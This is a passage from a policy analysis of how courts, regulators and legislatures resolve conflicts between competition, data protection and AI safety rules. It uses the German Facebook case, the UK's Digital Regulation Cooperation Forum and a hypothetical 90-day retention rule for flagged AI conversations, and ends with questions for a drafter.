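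The court attached conditions to this power. The competition authority cannot depart from a data protection authority's decision on the same or similar terms. It must consult the data protection authorities if it is unsure what such a decision covers, if they are examining the same terms, or if they have not looked at them. It may go ahead if they raise no objection or do not answer within a reasonable time.

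Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) describes the compromise that ended the case in October 2024. Users can now choose whether Meta combines their data. Whatever they choose, Meta may still combine data for security, but only temporarily, for a period fixed in advance. The German authority had regularly consulted data protection authorities and the federal cybersecurity office. It left any remaining problems to other bodies, including the European Commission.

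This form of cooperation produced a sensible result, but it took more than five and a half years. Rules for AI models that developers replace every few months would need deadlines of weeks. Regulators can also agree on an interpretation before a dispute begins, as the Commission and Europe's privacy authorities did in their guidelines on sharing search data.

The UK has a standing forum for handling such conflicts, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). It began in July 2020 as a voluntary body, and its members are the competition authority, the data protection regulator, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), according to the FCA's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*. In its *2025/26 Workplan* (2025), the DRCF promised to "identify and resolve any points of conflict" in how its members' rules apply to AI. It also tested a service that gave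 companies informal advice from all four regulators. This is most useful to small companies, which cannot afford separate lawyers for each regulator's rules.

DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a single AI shopping assistant could raise concerns under data protection, network security, financial, online safety, competition and consumer law at once. In October the regulators followed it with a joint statement on personal AI agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026).

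But the forum has no statutory power to overrule a member, and none of its members is responsible for copyright or for catastrophic risk from AI. The UK's AI Security Institute and Intellectual Property Office are not members. The forum could therefore help with the 90-day rule's effect on privacy and competition, but not with the danger the rule is meant to prevent.

In the EU, the Commission is responsible for more of these aims. It enforces competition law, and its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, according to Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. These powers cover the AI Act's safety and copyright duties. National authorities enforce most data protection law, so regulators independent of the Commission can defend privacy when it conflicts with the Commission's aims.

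Legislatures have the best claim to choose between values, because voters can remove their members. They can also pay for a solution, which a court usually cannot. But they act slowly and often pass laws that leave conflicts unresolved.

It would be sensible for the legislature to make the main choice on the 90-day rule and leave the details to others. The legislature would decide whether providers may keep flagged conversations at all, set 90 days as a maximum, and fix a review date. A safety agency would define what the filters should flag and could shorten the period. It would need the opinion of the data protection authority, which would have, say, 30 days to respond. Courts would hear users' complaints and decide whether the rule goes too far.

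### Questions for a drafter

The order matters, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. Is the conflict real? The other law may already allow what the rule requires. For example, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership cites two German data protection authorities that see no breach of data minimisation when a developer needs a large dataset to prevent biased results.
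2. Would the rule work? If attackers can use an open-weight model that nobody monitors, keeping other people's conversations may achieve little.
3. Could a different design serve both aims, and who would pay for it? The drafter should compare costs for a small provider as well as a large one.
4. Does the rule remove something that the law never allows a government to trade away, such as the essence of a right? If so, the drafter has to change the rule, whatever its benefits.
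5. What is the break-even point, and do informed people who disagree about the risk fall on the same side of it? If they do not, the drafter should find out which estimate divides them.
6. Who bears the cost? If the same biologists appear in the flagged conversations every week, they need a way to get themselves cleared.
7. Which mistake would be harder to undo, and can the drafter make it less likely? Encrypting the stored conversations, for instance, would make a leak less harmful.
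8. Who settles the details, whom must they consult, and what happens if nobody answers in time?
9. What should providers count from the first day, and when does the rule end unless the evidence supports keeping it? For the 90-day rule, they should count the innocent people whose conversations staff read and the attackers whom only the older conversations revealed.
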